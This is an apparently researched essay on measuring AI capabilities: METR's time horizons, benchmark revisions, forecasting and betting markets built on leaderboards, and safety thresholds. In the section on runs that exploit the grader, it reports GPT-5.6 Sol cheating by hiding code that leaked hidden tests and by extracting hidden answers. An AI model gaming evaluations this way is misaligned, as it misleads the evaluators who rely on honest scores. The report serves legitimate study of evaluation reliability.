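METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to the switch in software from Vivaria to Inspect. When METR tested o3 on the old tasks, its horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. On the new tasks, it was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. Switching to Inspect therefore seems to shorten o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks but lengthen it by 3 on the new ones. Task by task, however, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better in Vivaria, and METR suspects that the Vivaria scaffold suited them slightly better.

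The revision had a clearer effect on the measured rate of progress. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, because the revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. This increased the horizon's implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Counting only models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models instead of retesting them.

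METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite an improvement, and the old one badly needed more long tasks. But part of the apparent acceleration came from the change in the test, so any trend that combines version 1 estimates for older models with version 1.1 estimates for newer ones needs to account for that change.

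On 3 March 2026, METR made a second correction, this time to its analysis. It had been fitting its curves with a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, without new runs or changes to the tasks.

### Why the strongest models have the widest intervals

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon well, METR needs many tasks that the model usually passes and many that it usually fails. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and none over 30 hours. Only five are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. For a model that passes most of the suite, a few long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve determine the estimate.

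METR computes its intervals by resampling its data thousands of times, first by groups of related tasks, then by tasks, then by attempts, and refitting the curve each time. If a sample omits a few of the long tasks that the model failed, the curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task. If a sample repeats those failures, the horizon drops to a few hours, so the upper limit moves much more than the lower one. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate under version 1 and 2.3 times the estimate with twice as many long tasks.

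That improvement didn't last, because the next model was more capable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Milestones of an eight-hour working day and a 40-hour week both fall inside the interval.

In its March note, METR recalculated the time horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. For most models the 50% horizon changed by 5% to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, less than a working day. The model had done extremely well on a few public tasks in machine-learning research, including one that it passed every time and Opus 4.5 never passed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR believes the scores are legitimate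 and that the drop illustrates how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Because of the curve's shape, better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, which improved on its real record, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, so the true gap between the two horizons is probably smaller than the published one. Most of these alternatives stay within METR's intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

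### Runs that exploit the grader

Models sometimes pass a task by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR sets the scores. By default, a cheating run counts as a failure.

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

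| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If the milestone is a time horizon of one working week, the model misses it under the standard rule and reaches it under the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as Opus 4.6's time horizon and below Claude Mythos Preview's, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

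The 270-hour estimate is the least credible because it is nine times as long as the longest task in the suite. Once the cheating runs count as passes, too few failures remain to bend the curve down within the range METR tested. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures at least gives a clear measure of how often the model solved the task under the rules. It probably understates what the model could do, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed without it. A better estimate would require METR to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks.

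The result also depends on how much cheating the reviewers catch, since an exploit they miss counts as a success. METR says the wording of the prompt and the task can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers with the same rule could still get different horizons.

Without a usable measurement, METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This is sensible, but it makes the verdict less independent than METR's usual ones. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

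A smaller case had come up in April with GPT-5.4. An AI-generated news report credited to Smith puts the model's time horizon at about 5.7 hours if exploits count as failures and 13 hours if they count as successes. By those figures, whether the model had reached an eight-hour horizon depended on the scoring rule.

### Human timings, tidy tasks and narrow domains

The unit itself is open to criticism, because METR has few measurements of how long the hardest tasks take people. It timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and estimated the other 26. In the March note, METR calculated that 80% of single human timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. Some of the tasks that look longest probably do so because METR overestimated their lengths, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this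 might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR considers anything from no reduction to 60% possible.

Another correction has the opposite effect. METR averages only successful human attempts, which leaves out evidence that a task is long, such as a person giving up after ten hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. It isn't clear which of the two errors is larger.

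The same analysis found that the doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. If every task really took twice as long as labeled, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the errors differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but couldn't test this without more data.

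The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven guide to its difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the log of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons passed through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. For longer tasks, difficulty rises close to linearly with the log of human time, so this doesn't undermine the comparison of later models.

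*How to game the METR plot* objects that the 2025 results depended on only 14 tasks that were one to four hours long. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps unintentionally. METR's comparison of public and private tasks partly answers this objection. It suggests that published solutions rarely make much difference, but it can't detect whether a model has trained on other problems in the same topics.

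METR largely accepts the criticism that its tasks are tidier than real work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it graded the work as a whole. It also compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who lack an established employee's context. Someone who already knew the project might finish an eight-hour task in the suite much faster.

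The size of this gap is in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from scores on ECI, Epoch AI's composite index, so some of the difference may come from the conversion. The companies may also define tasks and success differently from METR. But METR's caveats all give reason to expect a gap in this direction, and a factor of 30 is too large to ignore when translating a horizon into office work.

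METR responds to the concern about the narrow range of subjects by saying that it found similar exponential growth in other domains, but different horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A milestone given in hours is therefore incomplete unless it names the kind of work.

### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR's task suite could no longer reliably measure some models. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours and added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At that point it had published no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

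METR published its next update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that working week corresponds to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a slope of 0.6 per doubling would put the 80% horizon at about 8 hours.

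Results on the open-ended tasks supported a different conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such results are hard to express as a time horizon, because fitting the curve requires each attempt to be a clear success or failure. If every model fails a task, the curve can only show that their horizons are shorter than the task.

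## Forecasts and betting markets that depend on a leaderboard

A forecasting question must resolve to a single answer on a fixed date, whereas METR could publish three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and call none of them robust. When scores or benchmark versions disagree, whoever settles the question must choose which to use, and that choice can determine which forecasters are counted as right.

### The AI 2025 survey

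At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
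|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The accuracy of the combined median forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The actual score of 40.7% is 118 of the 290 private problems, and the median forecast was two problems lower. But OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. (Epoch AI writes "30%", which must mean points, because Binksmith and colleagues say that o3's 24% had already exceeded the earlier median.) The median forecast was therefore about 10% in the earlier group and about 50% in the later one. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how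 AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters before the announcement and 275 after it.

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high partly because the starting score was disputed. OpenAI had announced 71.7% for o3, and some respondents argued that a benchmark at 72% would soon be saturated. Binksmith and colleagues put the December 2024 record at 62%. They excluded o3's score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and their rules allowed only one. The AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, also started from 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives the best actual score as 74.5%. Faulty tasks are a weaker explanation for the overshoot, since models have now reached 97% on the same 500 tasks.

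### How the organisers chose a score

The survey asked for the best performance by any AI system, not the top entry on a particular leaderboard. A system could use any scaffold, but it could not cost more than paying people to do the same work equally well. It also could not submit several answers and keep whichever one the grader accepted. The organisers decided which results qualified.

This approach lets a question include results that no leaderboard lists, but forecasters then have to predict the organisers' judgement as well as the models' performance. On Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a betting market tied to the survey, traders argued over a 32% score that OpenAI had reported for its o3-mini model, more than double Epoch's own score for it. One trader thought companies had too strong an incentive to inflate their numbers. Another,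 Bayesian, replied that OpenAI had tested a more powerful system built on the same model, and that the question was about such systems. An earlier market had paid out on the 32%, yet in November 2025 Bayesian was unsure whether a separate market should use Epoch's runs or the highest reported score.

The organisers used Epoch's 40.7% as the final score, although the 24% they had given forecasters after o3's release came from OpenAI's test. OpenAI reported 25.2%, which the organisers lowered slightly to allow for cost. Epoch's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. The record therefore rose by 22 points in 2025 on Epoch's measurements, whereas the survey's figures imply a rise of about 17. A forecaster who correctly predicted a 22-point rise but added it to the survey's 24% would have overestimated the final score by about 5 points.

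The RE-Bench question specified the benchmark's seven original tasks, but the result of 1.13 came from a run of Gemini 3 Pro on only five. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them, but "best performance" in such a question covers only models that were tested in time.

### Why the OSWorld result changed

Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6% without stating a reason. The change decided Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* by moving the answer from the 60–70% band to the 70–80% band, which won. It also moved the score past the survey's human baseline of 72.4%, the share of tasks that computer science students had completed, so only the revised score could have supported a headline claiming human-level computer use.

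The benchmark had changed during the year. Its maintainers stopped reporting new scores on the original tasks and moved to a revised set called OSWorld-Verified. Traders compared results for two systems on both versions:

| System | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26–28% | About 36% |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent | 33–36% | About 31% |

The revision raised one score by at least 8 points and lowered the other, so which system scored higher depends on the version. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, first said that the question should be resolved using the best available estimate of the score on the original benchmark. A trader later concluded that OSWorld-Verified would count and bought shares in the band that eventually won. The market paid out based on AI Digest's figure.

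The 66.3% most likely belonged to a single model and the 72.6% to an agent built from several runs, so the version probably doesn't explain the correction. In the same discussion, the trader admitted overlooking that the question covered AI systems and not just models, and another participant hadn't noticed that the leaderboard showed only one category of entry by default. *Checking in on AI-2027* describes one such agent, which used GPT-5 and ten runs. It was also debatable whether ten runs broke the rule against multiple attempts. The trader thought they didn't, because the agent chose among its own attempts without seeing how they were graded.

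*Checking in on AI-2027* treats the two versions as practically interchangeable when it grades an old forecast, but the table above is evidence against that. Even "OSWorld" without the suffix wasn't one fixed test. Epoch AI explains that a July 2025 update changed most tasks, and that about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages that can change at any time.

### A question that lost its subject

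Four of the survey's questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks. One concerned persuasion, which OpenAI then rated as a medium risk, and the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that the rating would rise to high by the end of 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, saying it would handle the subject through rules for its models and products. The organisers recorded the question as not applicable, which was fairer than recording a "No", because OpenAI's decision to stop publishing the rating is not evidence of how persuasive its models were.

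The questions on cybersecurity and autonomy remained valid because OpenAI's models had reached the relevant levels before the change. In May the organisers expected the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to lapse too, since the new framework tracks those risks differently. In December they resolved it "Yes", partly because they had become willing to treat the new category as a continuation of the old one. A forecaster who had given it a low probability therefore turned out to be wrong on a question that the organisers had not expected to count.

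### The published number and the ability behind it

Epoch AI concluded that the respondents had mostly been right about benchmarks but had greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue ($16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion actual). Nobody knew at the time that 43% of the problems in FrontierMath's main tiers were faulty. Epoch's rescaling rule gives

$$\frac{40.7\%}{1-0.43} \approx 71\%,$$

with a standard error of about 5 points. The respondents were right about the number that Epoch would publish. If they also meant that the best model would solve 40% of such problems when correctly stated and graded, they were about 30 points too low. If the best model also passed one in ten of the faulty problems, its success rate on the sound ones was 64%, which is still far above the forecast.

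The error in the benchmark also gave forecasters bad feedback. Epoch AI's analyst had expected scores well over 50% and thought that even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast, since about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. When the result was 40.7%, the analyst concluded that the difficulty levels didn't separate the problems models could solve from those they couldn't, and that the forecast had given too much weight to o3's sudden jump. Both criticisms may be fair, but a forecast of 75% was within 4 points of the rescaled score. Anyone who became more cautious after the survey may have been correcting for an error that was largely in the benchmark.

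Metaculus's question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved "No". It was very unlikely to resolve "Yes", however capable the models were, because some of the benchmark's problems were faulty. A model that solved every sound problem would still have needed credit for about two thirds of the faulty ones to reach 85%.

"No" was probably the right answer about ability too, because 71% is more than two standard errors below 85%. But the margin was about 14 points instead of the apparent 44. Forecasters on Metaculus had tried to allow for faulty problems. One consideration listed against a "Yes" was an error rate of "probably 10%", which would have left the threshold barely achievable. One listed for a "Yes" was a recent result of 49%. That figure matches the share of problems that ChatGPT Agent solved at least once in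 16 runs in Epoch AI's 2025 study, a much more generous count than an ordinary score.

When a question asks whether a score will pass a threshold, forecasters can be right about both the number and the ability even if the benchmark is badly wrong. Benchmark errors matter more when the question asks for an exact score. With the rescaled FrontierMath score, a forecast that had seemed accurate turns out to be too low, like those for Cybench and revenue.

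### What questions for 2026 did about version 2

Epoch released the corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, when many questions about that year's scores were already open. Their authors had made different provisions for a revision:

| Question | Rule or outcome |
|---|---|
| Best Tier 4 score by the end of 2026 (Manifold) | Use an updated version if its difficulty is comparable |
| Over 80% before 2027 (Manifold) | Only the original benchmark counts |
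| Best Tier 4 score before September 2026 (Metaculus) | Annulled |

Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* matches a question in the AI 2026 survey. If Lifland, who has the final say, accepts version 2 and the 98% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, the answer falls in the top band of 90% or more, which traders at one point gave a 4% chance. The rule requires "comparable difficulty", and the corrected problems do seem comparable to the problems as originally intended. But GPT-5.5's score doubled between the versions, so a trader who bet on a low score could argue that the test became much easier in practice.

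Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* excludes new tiers and new problems. Its author evidently wanted to keep the question from shifting to different problems, such as those in Tier 4, and didn't mention corrections to existing ones. If "original" means version 1, its faulty problems make "No" almost certain. If version 2 counts as the original with its mistakes fixed, the answer is already "Yes", because two models scored 87% or more in June. Traders on a third market, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, at one point gave a 99% chance that an AI would reach 80% on Tiers 1–3, so they probably expected version 2 to count.

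Metaculus annulled its Tier 4 question, probably because of the change in version. The other questions in the same group, *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, resolved normally, including those on ARC-AGI-2 (91%) and OSWorld-Verified (87.4%). Annulment avoids rewarding people for guessing how an administrator would interpret a word, but it also discards every forecast, including the well-reasoned ones.

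### Which company has the best model

Far more money depends on a leaderboard of human votes. On the Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a user types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. Contrary Research explains that the Arena converts these votes into scores with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the usual scale, if models $i$ and $j$ have scores $R_i$ and $R_j$, then

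$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

The Arena finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that have rarely been paired by using their results against other models. Only the differences between scores matter, and there is no maximum score or answer key.

On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,528, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). By the formula, an 11-point lead means users would prefer Carbon's answer 51.6% of the time. The Arena would need nearly 4,000 direct votes between the two models to distinguish that rate from an even split, if those votes were the only evidence. A market on the "best" model may pay out in full on a difference that most users wouldn't notice.

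### Style control

People tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type, even when a plainer answer is just as good. In August 2024 the Arena's team, then called LMSYS, tried to separate the two influences. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) begins with users' complaints that GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Claude surprisingly low. Style control adds a term to the model for the difference in length and formatting between the two answers:

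$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma \cdot x.$$

Here $P$ is the chance that $i$ wins, $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the models' strengths, $x$ measures how much longer and more heavily formatted $i$'s answer is than $j$'s, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that difference on voters. The Arena estimates the strengths and $\gamma$ together, then ranks the models by $\beta$, which estimates how they would do if their answers had the same style.

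Suppose model A beats model B in 54% of votes, but A's answers are longer, and the fitted $\gamma$ implies that the extra length alone would give A 56%. The same votes then put A 28 points ahead of B with style control off and 14 points behind with it on.

LMSYS found that style control changed the ranking. Without it, a model gains from padding its answers, but style control can also penalise a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful detail, since it doesn't distinguish that detail from padding.

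Polymarket, a betting exchange, runs separate markets for the two settings under almost identical names that don't show which setting applies. For 30 June 2026, Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* used the leaderboard with style control on. The market listed in Orrery's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* used the same leaderboard at the same minute with style control off.

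In practice the two settings have often agreed. DeFi Rate lists past winners with style control off, and the trading site Accrue keeps the other series, from Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* to Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January?*:

| Date | Winner, on | Winner, off | Volume, on | Volume, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Google | Google | $0.3 million | $2.9 million |
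| 30 November 2025 | Google | Google | $0.9 million | $7.5 million |
| 31 December 2025 | Google | Google | $2.4 million | $36.3 million |
| 31 January 2026 | Google | Google | $1.1 million | $29.0 million |

The closest these results came to a split was in August 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that GPT-5 ranked first in every category on the Arena. The market in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, with style control off, nevertheless resolved in Google's favour on 31 August. The setting may explain the difference, but the two observations are about two weeks apart, so Google could also have overtaken GPT-5 in between. The setting could in principle decide a bet, but these results give no sign that it has often done so.

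Most of the money is bet on the Arena's ranking without style control, but the default ranking applies it. A bettor who opens the leaderboard to see which model is first may therefore be looking at the wrong ranking.

### Two exchanges and one leaderboard

A larger difference is that people bet on companies in Polymarket's main monthly market, but on individual models on the rival exchange Kalshi. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but every model Kalshi listed lost. All of Kalshi's contracts had also settled "No" in July and September, when Anthropic won on Polymarket. The leader in those months was apparently a model that Kalshi had not listed. Someone who correctly predicted the winning company could still have lost money by betting on one of its other models.

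Kalshi and Polymarket also differ in smaller rules. On 31 December 2026 Kalshi will check the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern Time and Polymarket at noon, so a new leader between those times would change only Polymarket's result. Kalshi breaks ties by score, then by number of votes, then by which model came out first. Polymarket breaks them by score, including decimals that the leaderboard doesn't display, and then by alphabetical order, which favours Anthropic over Google and Google over xAI. DeFi Rate warns bettors that a price difference between the exchanges doesn't guarantee a profit, because opposite bets on the two could both lose.

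Polymarket has gradually tightened its rules. In August 2025 they used the highest score and broke ties alphabetically. The 2026 rules use rank first, then score. By August 2026, the rules for Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* gave the exact address of the ranking without style control, excluded models that the Arena had marked "AutoEval", and fixed the list of models at the start, counting any newcomer as "Other". Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* does not exclude "AutoEval" models. If such a model led the ranking on 31 December, the year-end and monthly markets could resolve to different companies.

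### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

All these markets rest on the assumption that people can use the model on the leaderboard. That was not true in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was customised to please voters and differed from the one it released. The Arena's team said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The team published more than 2,000 of the contests for people to judge, added the released version to the ranking and promised to change its policies.

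*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper published later that month, argued that the problem went beyond Meta. Its authors had entered an open model, Aya Expanse, and noticed that the Arena showed it to users less often than commercial models. In an extract that Willison reproduces, they say they questioned the organisers in November 2024 and learned that a few companies were testing several private variants of a model. The Arena published a policy on testing the following month.

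Private testing can raise a score even if no variant is better than the others. If a company tests ten equally good variants, and chance typically moves each score by 5 points, the best of the ten will on average score nearly 8 points above its true level. New votes on the chosen variant would remove that advantage, but not the effect of choosing a variant because its manner actually appeals to voters, which was the issue in the Llama episode. Uneven sampling, by contrast, makes the scores of models that appear less often less precise, but not necessarily lower.

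LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected part of the criticism as unsupported by evidence. It said that the site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. That policy is reasonable for a free chat service but less suitable for measuring models, because a new entrant needs votes to show that it belongs among the best. The organisers had already agreed that Llama 4 showed a need for clearer rules, and whatever those rules allow also affects any market that depends on the Arena.

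### How to write a question that can be settled

A good forecasting question identifies the benchmark version and specifies how later changes to the benchmark affect the question. It should treat added problems and corrected answers separately, because adding harder problems changes what is being forecast, while fixing a wrong answer key usually brings the score closer to what the forecaster had in mind. The phrases "comparable difficulty" and "the original benchmark" both leave the treatment of repairs open to interpretation. Manifold's *When in 2026 will OS-World Verified be saturated by AI models?* is void if the benchmark is "substantially modified", but it sets no threshold for "substantially". A numerical threshold would help, such as changes to more than 5% of the tasks.

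The question should also say whose run counts, and the starting figure should come from the same source. It should specify the number of attempts, the budget, the use of scaffolds and, on the Arena, style control. Dates need more care than they usually get, because a model's release, its test and the publication of its score can fall in different months. The AI 2026 survey lets Lifland include models tested after the year has ended, but a fixed grace period would be more predictable.

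For FrontierMath Erdős, such a question might read: "Will a model released by 31 December 2027 resolve at least 10 of the 68 original conjectures, in a run by Epoch AI with one attempt and at most $300 per conjecture, published by 31 January 2028?" Fallback rules could keep the threshold at the same share of the remaining conjectures if Epoch removes any from the set, and void the question if Epoch publishes no qualifying run.

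An exact limit of $300 would exclude a model that solved the problems for $301, though most people who care about AI in mathematics would count that as a success. A similar limit excluded one of Astra's proofs. A trusted judge can deal with such cases, and with outright cheating, better than a rule written a year earlier. A sensible compromise is to let the rules decide ordinary cases and give a named judge power only over events the rules don't mention.

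Even a perfectly worded question can have an uninformative answer if its threshold is badly chosen. The question writer should estimate what score a fully capable model would get, then set the threshold low enough to allow for undiscovered faults in the benchmark. On version 1 of FrontierMath, a threshold of 85% mostly tested whether the benchmark was sound, and 50% would have been a better test of the models.

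## Safety thresholds and laws that rely on capability tests

Developers and governments use capability tests to decide whether a model needs stronger protection, for example because it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If they miss a dangerous ability, someone may use it to do serious harm, and if the model's weights are public, nobody can recall them. If they wrongly conclude that a model is dangerous, the company pays for security it didn't need and some biologists can't get answers to legitimate questions. Most people would consider missing a real danger much worse than raising a false alarm.

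### How sure a decision-maker needs to be

Let $p$ be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, $C_M$ the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. Without protections the expected loss is $pC_M$, and with them it is $(1-p)C_F$. Protections are therefore worth applying when

$$pC_M > (1-p)C_F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability that the model has the capability is above 1/(1+9), or 10%. When that probability is near 10%, the company is right to raise an alarm even though about nine in ten such alarms will be false.

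Under this rule, noise in a test can be a reason to turn protections on. Suppose the danger starts at a true score of 60%, a model scores 55%, and the company has no other evidence. If the standard error is 3 points, the chance that the true score is at least 60% is about 5%, and the company can leave the protections off. If the standard error is 4 points, the chance is about 11%, and the company should turn them on, even though the model got the same score.

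Whether the evidence justifies a protection also depends on what the protection costs and how well it works. Withholding a model costs far more than filtering its answers about pathogens, so the evidence may justify only the filter. If the filter would prevent only half of the harm, using it saves 4.5 times the cost of a false alarm instead of nine times, and the threshold for using it rises to 18%.

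### Precautionary decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under level 3 (ASL-3). Those protections make the model's weights harder to steal and restrict help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but Opus 4 did so much better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the key tests that the company "could not rule out the need". Its policy allows it to apply stricter protections even when it is not sure a model needs them. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold, and that it had ruled out the need for the next level up.

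OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, and the *ChatGPT agent system card* says this was a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model met the definition. OpenAI gave the same reason when it applied the classification to GPT-5. In 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first of OpenAI's Instant models to be treated as High, in both biology and cybersecurity.

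These classifications are easy to mistake for milestones. Fortune (2025) explained OpenAI's label as meaning that ChatGPT agent can give novices meaningful assistance with known biological or chemical threats, although OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence for this. A precautionary label shows that a company thought the risk worth guarding against, but it does not prove that the model has the ability.

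Both decisions are consistent with the unequal-cost rule, but neither company published a probability or said how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. "Could not rule out" might mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, only the 40% chance would justify the extra protection.

### Staff opinion in place of a saturated test

By 2026 some tests were too easy to show that a model was below a safety threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns whether a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead. None of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, even with better scaffolds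 and tools, and the company concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

The staff were in a good position to judge because they use the model for the work the threshold describes. But their unanimous "no" doesn't show how likely they thought it was that the model had reached the threshold. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 20%, they would still have answered "no", yet the rule that treats a missed threshold as nine times as bad as unneeded protections would have called for protections. Asking each of them for a percentage would have been more useful. They also work for the same employer and see much of the same evidence, so their answers are weaker evidence than 16 independent opinions.

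Critics think this system leaves too much to the developer, which writes the threshold, picks the tests, interprets the results and can later change the policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of weakening its promises around the release of Opus 4. One reader of the article's forum version wondered whether treating the model "as if" it had reached ASL-3 meant Anthropic had technically not broken its original commitment.

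The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, takes a more favourable view of such discretion. NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without waiting for definitive evidence, and for its detailed system card and extensive external testing. This is a good defence of using judgement to increase protection, but a weaker defence of the Opus 4.6 decision, in which Anthropic had a product to sell and relied on its own employees' judgement to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

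### The EU's computing threshold and Annex XIII

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, reduces that discretion by starting from a threshold that doesn't depend on any capability test. If training a general-purpose model took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), regulators presume that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. Models with high-impact capabilities are classed as having "systemic risk", and their developers must evaluate them, test them adversarially and reduce the risks they find.

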